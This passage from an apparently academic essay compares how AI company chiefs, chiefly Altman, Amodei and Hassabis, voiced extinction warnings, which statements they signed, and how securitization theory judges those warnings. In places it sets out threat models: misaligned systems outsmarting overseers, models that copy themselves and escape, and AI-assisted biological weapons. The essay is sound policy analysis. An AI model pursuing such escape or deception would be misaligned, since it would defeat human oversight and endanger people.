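Some of these people were added to the list later. The Internet Archive's 31 May copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) includes Sutskever, Murati, Schulman, Suleyman, Mostaque and the three chiefs, but not Zaremba, the two xAI co-founders, Bill Gates or the congressman Ted Lieu. The xAI entries cannot date from May in their present form, because Musk announced the company only in July 2023. Other entries are out of date. The Center still lists Suleyman as head of Inflection, although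 *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) notes that he moved to Microsoft in March 2024.

An executive whose name is missing from the earliest copy may still have signed, because the organisers checked each signature by email or personal contact and were still working through new ones after the launch. The Center later counted 600 signatories.

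The two labels bear on what sort of authority each chief lent the statement. The Center for AI Safety seems to have sorted people by whether they worked on AI, not by eminence. It listed Martin Hellman and Joseph Sifakis under "Other Notable Figures", though both had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work outside AI. The sorting was also rough, since a longer version of its list has a director of marketing science at Meta among the scientists.

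The division is reasonable for the chief executives. Hassabis has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience and Amodei has one in physics, and both did AI research before they ran companies. Altman dropped out of a computer science degree at Stanford and became known as a start-up investor. If a speaker's standing with the audience helps a securitizing move, Hassabis and Amodei could offer technical judgement as well as their positions. Altman mainly offered his position, which let him see what OpenAI was building in a way few outsiders could.

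An academic critic might reply that this difference in expertise matters little, because knowing how to train a model does not make anyone good at forecasting extinction, on which nobody has a track record. Hassabis and Amodei were listed as "AI Scientists", but they also ran AI companies and so were not disinterested. Hinton and Bengio, the first two names on the list, had the same expertise but no AI company to run, which made them more impartial witnesses.

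### The executives who stayed out

Meta's leaders were the most conspicuous absentees, and the organisers noted in their press release that they had not signed. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, responded on Twitter that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist yet. His absence comes closest to a known refusal, because he publicly rejected the statement's premise.

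Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had taken a similar view for years. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". In April 2024 he was more careful, saying that nothing Meta or its rivals would work on in the next year was "in the ballpark" of existential risk. He had a commercial reason to play down the danger. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook might harm the world. Commercial interest could therefore be a reason to discount some executives' dismissals of the risk as well as others' warnings.

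At Microsoft and Google, senior staff signed but the chief executives did not. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *Wired* in June 2023, a few weeks after his chief technology officer signed, that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". The position of Google's Sundar Pichai is harder to determine. In April 2023 he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that the downside of AI was that at some point "humanity loses control of the technology it's developing". In a voice-over, the interviewer then explained this as a matter of disinformation and fake images, and it is not clear whether Pichai meant only that or a more general loss of control.

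The others said less, or said it later:

- Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies train their models on, told the *New Yorker* in November 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. He compared it to a microwave oven.
- Tim Cook of Apple, asked about extinction on American breakfast television in June 2023, called for regulation and did not address the question.
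- Andy Jassy of Amazon wrote to shareholders in April 2024 about the astonishing benefits to come and did not mention extinction.

There seems to be no public record that any of these men refused an invitation to sign. Huang and Nadella disagreed with the statement's premise, or at least with its urgency. Cook's and Jassy's silence could reflect disbelief, indifference or legal advice.

Musk's absence is the oddest, because no prominent businessman had warned of extinction more often. When he launched xAI in July 2023, he said one of its purposes was preventing human extinction, according to Fortune (2023). He doesn't appear to have explained why he didn't sign. His case suggests that executives who didn't sign weren't always denying the danger.

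Except for Hassabis, whose laboratory belonged to Google, the chief executives in the table all ran private companies. None ran a technology giant, and some writers have since used this fact to argue against the theory that the warnings served the industry's interests.

### Two texts that asked for something

The pause letter of March 2023 called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. Its signatories also complained of an "out-of-control race". More than 1,000 people signed within days, and the total eventually passed 30,000. Musk, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell were among them. Few signatories came from the leading laboratories, and the three chiefs did not sign.

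Altman objected at the time that the letter calling for a pause lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", and he repeated his opposition at the Senate hearing. Meyer remarked that the 22-word extinction statement hardly had more nuance. Unlike the letter, the statement did not call for a pause. The Decoder observed in 2025 that the letter had done nothing to slow the industry.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be safe and controllable. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, reported more than 1,000 signatures,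 including those of Hinton, Bengio and Russell.

Russell defended the proposal by citing the companies. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), he describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures on a technology that "according to its developers" has a significant chance of causing extinction. Speech act theory would predict this, because once the executives had committed themselves to the claim that the danger was real, other people could use it as a premise for measures the executives did not support.

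The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists six signatories employed by Anthropic, five by Google DeepMind and four by OpenAI, none of them in their company's leadership. It lists no signatories from Meta or xAI.

| Text | Request | Altman | Amodei | Hassabis | Musk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six-month halt to training beyond GPT-4 | No | No | No | Yes |
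| Extinction statement, May 2023 | No specific measure | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibition, with conditions for lifting it | No | No | No | No |

### Do they sign only what costs them nothing?

The table suggests that executives sign warnings but not restrictions on themselves. Musk's record is consistent with this, even though he signed the pause letter. He had no model to pause at the time, and he had registered an AI company in Nevada that same month, so a halt would have held back his future competitors. By October 2025, xAI was training some of the largest models in the world, and a prohibition would have applied to him. This doesn't show why he signed in one case and not the other, since he had publicly expressed fears about AI long before xAI existed.

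Mostaque is a partial exception. He signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement in 2023 while running Stability AI, but the company was known for generating images and was not about to surpass GPT-4, so the pause would have affected OpenAI far more than him. Peng Zhang is a better counterexample. He signed the superintelligence statement while chief executive of Z.ai, a Chinese developer of large language models, and a prohibition would have restricted his company. Z.ai's status as a frontier AI company is debatable because its models trailed the best American ones. No head of an American frontier company signed the statement.

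Bill Gates declined to support the pause, although he had held no formal position at Microsoft since 2020. He told Reuters that asking one group to stop would not solve the problem, and he later signed the extinction statement. A chief executive could likewise be sincere about the risk but think a pause useless, and refuse to stop first because he expects his rivals to carry on.

That excuse is weaker for the 2025 statement, because a prohibition would have bound rivals too. An executive could still doubt that anyone would enforce it, especially in another country, or think the wrong people would decide what counted as a scientific consensus. But the executives who had called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority were by then openly competing to build superintelligence. Two weeks after the 2025 statement, Suleyman, who had signed in 2023, announced a new superintelligence team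 at Microsoft.

The rule also needs a qualification for Amodei. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", asking the United States government to help build the means to slow AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and several of his co-founders among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The day before its publication, Amodei had called for "mandatory safety testing", according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Such testing would apply to Anthropic, just as the licensing Altman requested in 2023 would have applied to OpenAI.

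Both men had therefore asked governments for rules that would apply to their own companies, as long as the rules also applied to their competitors. Neither had signed a call for an immediate halt or a ban. "Pacing the Frontier" comes closer to asking for a restriction than the 2023 statement did, because its signatories wanted a government to be able to slow them down, but they did not say when it should.

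## How did the three chiefs differ in the danger they described?

The extinction statement let people sign without saying how AI might kill everyone or when. In their other public remarks of 2023, the three chiefs answered those questions differently. Altman and OpenAI wrote mainly about future systems far more capable than people. Amodei told the Senate that within two to three years AI might help people make biological weapons. Hassabis stressed how little anyone knew and compared the danger with climate change. They also asked governments for different things.

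### Altman's worst case

At an event for venture capitalists in San Francisco on 12 January 2023, an audience member asked Altman for his best and worst cases for AI. He said the best case was so good that anyone who described it would sound crazy, and the bad case was "lights out for all of us". *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT* (Bove, 2023) reported the remark two weeks later but left out what Altman said next.

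According to the machine-made transcript of StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (2023), Altman then said that in the short term he was more worried about "an accidental misuse case", in which someone gets hold of a very powerful system. He broke off before explaining what that person would do with it. He said it was "not like the AI wakes up and decides to be evil", and that traditional AI safety thinkers revealed more about themselves than they intended when they described what an AGI would be like.

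Some readers of LessWrong, a forum whose members have long debated loss of control, disliked this answer. In the comments on *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, one accused Altman of "inventing a guy to be mad at". The complaint was fair, because the usual argument requires only a capable machine with the wrong goal, as Altman had explained in his 2015 blog post. Another commenter agreed that misuse would do more of the harm in the short term, but thought the short term might not last long and noted that the two dangers can overlap. If a thief steals a model from OpenAI and runs it recklessly, the company may call that misuse, even though the model's own behaviour could be what turns the theft into a catastrophe.

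### OpenAI's two essays

Altman chose his words more carefully in February. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which he later cited in a footnote to his Senate testimony, describes two ways a superintelligent system could do "grievous harm to the world". The system might pursue goals its makers did not intend (misalignment), or an autocratic government might gain a decisive lead in building one.

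In the essay's best-known sentence, OpenAI acknowledges that some people in the field think the risks are fictitious, and says it would be "delighted" if they were right but will "operate as if these risks are existential". This is a promise about conduct, and it commits OpenAI to less than a warning would, because a company can act as if the risks are existential without predicting that they are. But outsiders can compare the promise with the company's behaviour.

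OpenAI favoured independent audits before new releases, but it left many of its specific commitments for later. "At some point", it said, developers might need outside review before starting to train a system, and the most advanced might have to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they used. On his blog, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander compared this to an oil company's promise to do whatever environmentalists asked once climate change became a real threat (Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*). The comparison is sharp but a little unfair, because climate change was already well under way, while OpenAI's models of early 2023 could not do most of what the company feared.

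On 22 May, six days after the Senate hearing, Altman published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) with the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They were also more direct than Altman had been with the senators, writing, "Given the possibility of existential risk, we can't just be reactive."

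Their model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that governments are not diverting nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. A similar authority for AI would inspect any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict how developers deployed their systems. Companies could adopt some of its rules voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then impose them. The authority would focus on existential risk and leave issues such as what an AI may say to each country. The three authors also suggested that the leading developers might agree on a maximum yearly growth in capability, or join a single project set up by governments.

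They wanted no "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits" for systems below the threshold. They considered the risks of existing systems "commensurate with other Internet technologies". Altman had made the same distinction when he told Senator Hirono that licensing was not meant for the models that existed then.

Inspectors can watch for attempts to make weapons from uranium partly because enriching it takes a specialised plant. OpenAI hoped that computing power and electricity use would be similarly easy to track. But the same post argued against trying to stop superintelligence altogether, because that would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and might still fail. The two claims are hard to reconcile. If an authority can catch a company that exceeds the permitted rate of growth, it can presumably also do so when the permitted rate is zero. OpenAI could reply that a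 complete ban gives people more reason to cheat, and that falling costs will let ever smaller groups build dangerous systems, though falling costs would also weaken its proposed inspectorate.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, which the company published on 8 March 2023, describes two sources of danger. One is a system that is more competent than human experts and has goals that conflict with theirs. People might not notice what such a system was doing wrong, just as a chess novice cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves. The other is rapid progress, which could disrupt economies and the balance of power, and push companies or countries into a race to deploy systems they cannot trust.

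Anthropic did not say how likely a catastrophe was, because it did not know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. It set out three possibilities:

- **Optimistic:** existing techniques are already largely good enough, and the main dangers are misuse and social upheaval.
- **Intermediate:** a catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it.
- **Pessimistic:** nobody can control a system more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

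The company described a role for itself in each case. In the pessimistic one, it would gather evidence that safety techniques could not work and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could prevent dangerous systems from being developed. It admitted that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems existed. This is a serious problem for the plan, because the evidence might arrive too late.

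In a footnote, Anthropic said it expected developers to use about a thousand times more computation in their largest training runs within five years. From this it inferred a chance of more than 10 per cent that "broadly human-level" AI would arrive within a decade, which is not an estimate of the chance of disaster.

The software designer Andy Matuschak found the essay unpersuasive, writing in *Anthropic*, a page of his reading notes, partly because it never discussed how the incentives of founders, funders and employees would all push the company to go faster. He overstated this slightly, since the essay mentions competitive races and acknowledges that working on AI may have biased its authors. But it does not discuss what Anthropic's own investors and staff stood to gain.

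### Amodei's warning about biological weapons

Amodei testified on 25 July, alongside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. His *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023) divides the risks by how soon they were expected. Short-term risks, such as bias and misinformation, had already arrived or soon would. Medium-term risks were two to three years away and came mainly from people who might misuse AI that had become much better at science. Long-term risks came from increasingly autonomous systems and might in the extreme case be "a threat to humanity as a whole".

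He called these long-term risks "at least potentially real" and mentioned that he had signed the extinction statement. He paraphrased it as saying that the risks were "a challenge humanity should not neglect", which is milder than the sentence he had signed. The word "extinction" does not appear in his testimony. He thought the long-term risks were too abstract and distant to make policy for directly, and recommended tackling nearer ones as practice.

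Amodei most wanted the senators to attend to the medium-term risks, especially biological weapons. Over the previous six months, Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts to find out whether AI models could supply the knowledge weapon-makers need but can't find on Google or in textbooks. They found that existing models could fill in some of the missing steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, Amodei said there was a substantial risk that in two to three years models without proper safeguards would be able to fill in all of them, which would let many more people carry out a large-scale attack.

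The study is hard to assess. Amodei described it "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators a private briefing. Anthropic said in a blog post the next day that the experts had spent more than 150 hours on testing. Amodei had a good reason for discretion, since an attacker could have learned from a full account which steps a model could help with. But listeners could not tell how many steps the experts had tested, or how much more useful the models were than a search engine and a library. An attacker also needs equipment, materials and laboratory skill. Amodei did not deny this, and described scarce knowledge as "one of the things that currently keeps us safe".

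Amodei's extrapolation was less precise than it sounded. He measured the power of an AI system roughly by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the efficiency of the training algorithms. By his estimates, the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling every year. Together, these estimates imply growth of about 6- to 20-fold a year, or anywhere from 30-fold to 8,000-fold over two to three years. Neither total shows which laboratory problems a model will learn to solve. In November, Amodei said in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the general trend was predictable but that it was very difficult to predict when AI would acquire a particular skill.

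He asked Congress for three things:

- **Security.** The United States should protect the whole supply chain, from chip-making machines to the trained models on companies' servers, and should require companies such as Anthropic to meet strict cybersecurity standards.
- **Tests.** New models should have to pass safety tests during training and before release, with threats to national security taking priority.
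- **Research on testing.** Congress should fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that specialises in measurement, because nobody yet knew how to test AI models reliably.

Amodei warned that such tests might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development, and that this may be a necessary outcome". This was a concession from the head of a company that sold AI, although he hoped companies would instead compete to build the first systems that could pass.

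He gave the senators no probability of catastrophe. In October, on a podcast hosted by the investor Logan Bartlett, he put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent, without showing how he had arrived at the figure. It covered failures of the AI itself, misuse by people or states, and conflicts that AI might provoke. It included disasters that would leave survivors, so it was not an estimate of extinction risk.

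### What the senators made of it

Nobody said "extinction" or "existential" at the hearing in May. In July Blumenthal used both words in his opening remarks, before any witness spoke. He had read the written testimony, and by then the extinction statement had been public for eight weeks. He also said the dangers were "not just extinction, but loss of jobs", which had been his worst nightmare in May. His first question to the witnesses was about the 2024 election.

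The other three senators mostly pursued their own concerns, as Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing shows. Amy Klobuchar asked about faked political videos and about callers who imitate a grandchild's voice to get money. Marsha Blackburn asked about privacy and songwriters' incomes. Hawley wanted to know who controlled Anthropic. He cited press reports that Google had invested $300 million for a stake of at least 10 per cent, and Amodei said this sounded "broadly correct". Hawley suggested that combining Anthropic's model with Google's search engine would help Google's profits and hurt consumers.

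Hawley took up Amodei's first recommendation, which concerned the supply chain. He asked what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to AI production and called for "strategic decoupling" from China. Amodei replied that new American chip factories might take five to seven years to build, while some "very scary applications" were only two to three years away.

TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) reported that senators of both parties had expressed alarm about a possible biological attack, but in the transcript only Blumenthal asked about one. Amodei had warned about people using AI to make a pathogen. Blumenthal instead described an AI that could "on its own, develop a pandemic virus", decide who should be president or poison Washington's water supply. He combined the misuse that Amodei expected soon with the loss of control that Amodei thought was further off.

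Amodei again separated the risks of truly autonomous models from the biological ones in his answer. He said the autonomous risks would come later, but "might not be a whole, whole lot" later, although in writing he had called the long-term risks distant. When Hawley asked at the end what Congress should do first, Amodei said he was open to either a new agency or an existing one, as long as it acted fast. He suggested aiming for 2025 or 2026, and said "we're gonna have a really bad time" if there were no restraints by then.

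Blumenthal also drew a fairly technical lesson about testing models from the biological study, even though he had blurred the danger it described. He said that another company had used graduate students for the job Anthropic gave to experts, and asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei agreed that the standard of expertise had to be very high, but declined to criticise any company.

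### Hassabis and the climate

Hassabis published no equivalent of OpenAI's or Anthropic's essays in 2023, so his view has to be pieced together from interviews. In Time's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* (2023), published on the day of Altman's "lights out" remark, he advised against Facebook's old motto of moving fast and breaking things. In May he said that human-level AI could be "just a few years" away (Bove, *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*, 2023). In July the host of the podcast *Decoder* told listeners that Hassabis was "not shy that his goal is building an AGI", and moments later read out the extinction statement Hassabis had signed (Podchaser).

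In October, as Britain prepared to host its AI Safety Summit, Hassabis discussed "the potential extinction of the human race" with the BBC's Evan Davis, according to the programme description in Metacast's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis* (2023). Later that month he said the world should take the risk of AI as seriously as climate change. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* reported that he wanted international bodies modelled on the IPCC and CERN. Mustafa Suleyman, with whom he had founded DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had recently proposed an IPCC for AI.

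The United Nations set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its scientists assess published research and report to governments on what is known and how confidently, but the IPCC does no experiments of its own. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, does research that few countries could afford alone, and its member states share the cost. Neither body has regulatory powers, such as ordering emissions cuts or inspecting a company's data centre.

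These models suit a speaker who thinks the main problem is ignorance. Hassabis later explained that he had signed the extinction statement because credible people needed to oppose the idea that there was no risk. He said nobody knew how large the risk was or when it would arrive, but it was not zero, and he suspected it was significant. The last claim is the stronger one, since the risk of an asteroid strike next year is also not zero. He would have liked the statement to include another sentence about AI's benefits. He argued that very high stakes and very little knowledge are reason enough to study a danger. They could also be a reason to stop development until the study is finished, but he did not draw that conclusion.

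The comparison with climate change has weaknesses. Scientists have measured gradual warming for decades, but they might have no such record to study if an AI system escaped human control. The IPCC can also rely on a large published literature, whereas AI companies hold much of the information people most need about advanced AI. Anthropic, for example, had just told the Senate about a study it would not publish in full. A panel for AI would depend on companies like Google DeepMind to share what they knew.

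### The three warnings side by side

| | Altman | Amodei | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threat named** | Superintelligence that escapes control or that an autocratic government builds first; accidental misuse sooner | Biological weapons made with AI's help; loss of control later | Highly capable AI in general, with extinction as a possible result |
| **Time horizon** | Superintelligence conceivable within ten years | Two to three years for biological weapons, perhaps not much longer for autonomous systems | Human-level AI possibly in a few years; no date for a catastrophe |
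| **Evidence offered** | Expected progress and a comparison with nuclear energy | A six-month study, mostly unpublished, and trends in computing | Uncertainty, combined with his own judgement as a researcher |
| **Who is threatened** | The world | American national security first, humanity later | Humanity |
| **Measure requested** | An international inspectorate for the most powerful systems | Compulsory tests, security rules and research on testing | International bodies for assessment and research |
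| **Role of his own company** | Builds the systems, researches safety and adopts some rules early | Builds the systems, tests them and warns others | Builds the systems; he did not spell out a further role |

The differences are partly due to the occasion. Amodei was advising American legislators, who are responsible for American security, while OpenAI wrote its post for the whole world. Anthropic's March essay had been much closer to OpenAI's post, with a good deal about misaligned systems and only a little about misuse. But Amodei still chose what to emphasise, and he could have told the Senate mainly about loss of control, as Russell did at the same hearing.

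### How the danger shapes the remedy

Each man also compared AI to something different, and his comparison largely determined what he asked for. Altman compared AI to nuclear energy and wanted inspectors. Amodei compared it to cars and aeroplanes, which are useful but can be "lethal if designed badly or misused", and wanted manufacturers to test their products before selling them. Hassabis compared it to climate change and wanted scientists to report to governments.

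If the danger is a terrorist using a chatbot, a national regulator can do a lot about it without waiting for other countries, which matters when the threat is only two to three years away. The regulator can test whether a model gives out dangerous knowledge and keep the model off the market until it no longer does. It can also require companies to guard their models against theft, because a thief could remove the safeguards. Amodei worried for the same reason about powerful models that companies release for anyone to download. He told the senators that a company can cut off an abusive user while it runs the model itself, but that it can't do that once it has released the model.

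Loss of control is harder to handle nationally. If a laboratory in one country builds a system that nobody can stop, strict rules elsewhere won't protect anyone, so OpenAI had good reason to want an international authority. Treaties take years to negotiate, but OpenAI's horizon was a decade, which left time to propose one. Hassabis's panel is an earlier step. Governments that disagree about whether a danger exists are unlikely to accept inspectors, but an agreed scientific assessment might persuade them. By July 2026 he was also calling for an American watchdog with the power to screen advanced models (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)).

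These pairings of danger and remedy are not strict. Bengio pointed out at the July hearing that a virus made in a country without AI rules would spread to others, so Amodei's threat also called for international action. Amodei instead relied on controlling the supply chain. He argued that if the United States kept its lead and kept advanced chips from its adversaries, it would have "enough breathing room" to impose strict rules on its own companies. An inspectorate like the IAEA would need China's consent. A government could seek that consent while withholding chips, but treating China as an opponent would probably make it harder to negotiate.

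All three chiefs agreed that their companies should keep building. OpenAI argued that stopping was barely feasible, and Amodei argued that an American halt would hand the technology to adversaries. Hassabis later said that chips would keep improving during a long moratorium, so that when it ended, far more people could build dangerous systems than the few leading laboratories of 2023, whose heads all knew one another. OpenAI and Anthropic also maintained that safety researchers needed to work on the most capable models. If that is right, the companies are part of the remedy as well as the source of the danger. But a company that wanted to keep building would also say this, and outsiders could not easily check the claim without access to the same models.

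Amodei's forecast about biological weapons was the easiest to check, because he predicted a particular ability by a near date. In May 2025, 22 months after the hearing, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. The company said it could no longer rule out that the model would give significant help to someone trying to make such a weapon. That is roughly what Amodei had predicted, although the judgement was again Anthropic's own.

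## Do the warnings meet the tests of securitization theory?

According to Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's 1998 book on securitization theory, a speaker who follows the grammar of security describes a threat to survival, a point of no return and a possible way out. The speaker also needs standing with the audience, and the danger has to justify exceptional measures. Neither Altman's Senate testimony nor the extinction statement passes all five tests. Altman proposed a specific remedy but was vague about the threat. The statement's signatories named human extinction as the threat but didn't ask for exceptional measures.

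| Test | Altman's testimony | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to survival | Partly: "significant harm to the world" | Yes: extinction |
| Point of no return | Hinted at, in a test for models that can escape | No |
| Way out | Yes: licences, tests, audits, international standards | Only implied |
| Standing | Strong on the technology, weak on law and policy | Strong on the technology, though nobody had chosen the signatories to speak for humanity |
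| Exceptional measures | Ordinary in form, unusual for software | None |

### A threat without a deadline

The signatories came closest to passing the first test. They wrote "extinction" without adding "human", but most readers probably understood that humanity was the referent object. However, they called the danger a "risk" and placed it "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, so they claimed only equal priority with those dangers. A full securitizing move claims priority over everything else.

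At the Senate hearing, the senators used more alarming language than Altman. When Marcus compared existing AI systems to bulls in a china shop, Blumenthal suggested "a bomb in a china shop". Altman also named more than one thing to protect. He feared harm to the world, and in his opening remarks he said that powerful AI must be developed "with democratic values in mind", which made American leadership critical.

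A point of no return is the moment after which action comes too late. Extinction is irreversible, but that alone doesn't establish when it would be too late to act, and the statement gives no date. Altman described a gradual process in which people would learn from each new model. He also proposed testing whether models can copy themselves and escape. This suggests a point of no return, because nobody could be sure of deleting every copy of an escaped model, but he didn't say this explicitly.

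Booker thought it was already too late, saying there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle". That is a poor basis for an emergency appeal, because people can only adapt to what they can no longer prevent. Marcus replied that there were "more genies yet to come, from more bottles", citing machines that could improve themselves. His answer fits the theory better than anything Altman said that day, because it describes a line that people could still decide not to cross. But Marcus did not expect AI to wipe out humanity.

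### Is a licence an exceptional measure?

Altman did offer a way out. Besides proposing licensing, he told Durbin that "we do need something global" and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. He admitted that this sounded naive, but thought the United States could set standards that other countries would have to work with, because advanced chips were scarce and the US had power over the companies involved.

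Nobody at the hearing proposed suspending rights or acting in secret. Graham modelled his proposal on the licensing of nuclear power stations, and Marcus modelled his on the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medicines before companies can sell them. Booker pointed to the several federal agencies that regulate cars. Congress would create an AI agency by ordinary legislation, and a company that lost its licence could presumably challenge the decision in court.

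Whether a measure is exceptional also depends on the field, however, and Americans do not usually need a licence to write software. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) argue in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that a duty to report how a company trained and tested a large model belongs to normal politics, because aviation and pharmaceutical companies face similar duties. But they think governments would probably have to securitize AI to register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability. Altman's licensing scheme is closer to the second arrangement.

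Altman's exchange with Ossoff also points that way. Ossoff asked whether the law should forbid a dangerous capability in itself or only its use, and Altman said "both". On that view, a company could break the law by releasing a model that could do something harmful, even if the model never did it. This had some precedent in the United States, where until the 1990s the government classed strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export, but did not stop Americans from writing or using it at home.

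Altman was therefore asking for an ordinary policy tool to be used in a field where it was unusual. The pause letter of March 2023 passes this test more clearly because it called for a moratorium. It also complained of a race, which adds some of the urgency that the testimony and the extinction statement lack.

### The speaker as the source

The senators readily accepted Altman's standing. Blumenthal thanked him for drawing attention to "the pitfalls as well as the promise" of AI. When asked about drones, privacy law or legal liability, Altman said these subjects were outside his expertise.

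In the classic cases, the speaker's office allows him to act on the threat. For example, a defence minister who declares an emergency can often order the response. Altman had to ask Congress to create a licensing agency, and he did not offer to take the one step within his power, stopping his own company's work.

Altman's position was also odd because exceptional measures usually restrict someone other than the person calling for them. Governments that securitize migration restrict migrants, and the officials who raise the alarm often gain money or authority. Altman asked for limits on his own company as well as its rivals, which gave senators some reason to listen.

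Altman's warning also lacked a separate enemy. Security arguments usually separate "us", who are in danger, from "them", who are dangerous. Altman had named his own industry as the source of the harm he feared, so the people giving the warning belonged to both groups. China was a more familiar enemy. Graham said that no international body would work unless it dealt with China, and Coons worried that Chinese developers were building the Communist Party's values into their systems. If the main danger is that a hostile government gets ahead, an American AI company looks more like part of the defence than the source of the threat.

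### Five ways to hear the same sentence

If a chief executive says, "The technology we are building could kill everyone," his commitments depend on which speech act he has performed.

A chief who warns of a danger is committed to the danger being real, but he need not accept blame for it, just as a lifeguard can warn swimmers about a current he didn't cause. A chief who confesses to creating the danger also accepts responsibility, and can expect others to ask why he did it and whether he will stop. None of the three chiefs fully confessed in this sense, because they described the harm as in the future and their own research as part of the remedy.

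Asking for rules implies that the speaker wants them and believes the listener can provide them. The speaker doesn't have to think a disaster is likely, just as a landlord can support fire regulations without expecting a fire.

A disclaimer commits the speaker to much less. A pool owner who puts up a "no lifeguard" sign warns swimmers that they enter at their own risk, and hopes to avoid blame if somebody drowns. This is fair only if people can stay out of the water. Nobody can opt out of human extinction, so a company could not reasonably use a disclaimer to shift responsibility for it onto the public.

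Read as an advertisement, the warning is a boast that the speaker's technology is, or soon will be, extremely capable. It commits him to that claim, and customers may reasonably complain if the technology turns out to be mediocre, but it does not commit him to doing anything about the danger.

These readings can overlap, and different listeners may choose different ones. A senator may hear a request for rules, while an investor hears a forecast of the product's future abilities. The extinction statement is closest to a request because it is worded as a recommendation. But the signatories did not address it to any particular person or body, so no one had to answer.

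### Humanity against the nation

Buzan and Wæver introduced the term "macrosecuritization" in 2009 for securitizing moves on a larger scale than the state. The referent object may be a civilisation or all of humanity, and many smaller security concerns are presented as parts of one larger threat. During the Cold War, for example, Western governments could present a local insurgency or a foreign election as part of the struggle against communism. The extinction statement fits this description better than Altman's testimony, since its signatories gave no nation priority over the others.

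Securitizing moves on behalf of humanity have a poor record. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, Buzan and Wæver thought that people identify more durably with states and civilisations than with humanity, perhaps because having a rival strengthens their sense of identity. The political scientist Nathan Sears studied past attempts to securitize threats to humanity and concluded that such attempts fail mainly because great powers put their own power and security first.

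One of his cases was the international control of atomic energy. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority take charge of dangerous nuclear work everywhere, but it wanted to keep its own bombs until controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Both governments could see the danger to humanity, but neither trusted the other enough to go first, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

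In an uncomfortable parallel with AI, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in 2024 a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. The programme would be an exceptional measure in securitization theory's sense, but its purpose was to build the technology faster. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also consider the more extreme possibility that a country attacks a rival's data centres to stop it from gaining a decisive lead.

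However, they don't accept that national security always works against humanity's interests. A government that fears Chinese spies might make AI companies guard their models more closely, and so keep the models away from terrorists too. Rules against helping people to make biological weapons would protect foreigners as well as citizens. They point out that states first gave up such weapons for national reasons and only later negotiated a treaty against them. This counts in favour of Amodei's choice to address the Senate mainly about American security. His proposals for testing and security could have made everyone safer, although his argument for keeping ahead of China could also have encouraged a race.

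The ozone layer is an awkward exception to Sears's explanation. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which set a timetable for cutting the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But substitutes for those chemicals were being developed, and neither government expected the chemicals to decide the balance of power, whereas many officials expect AI to do so.

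### Precaution instead of emergency

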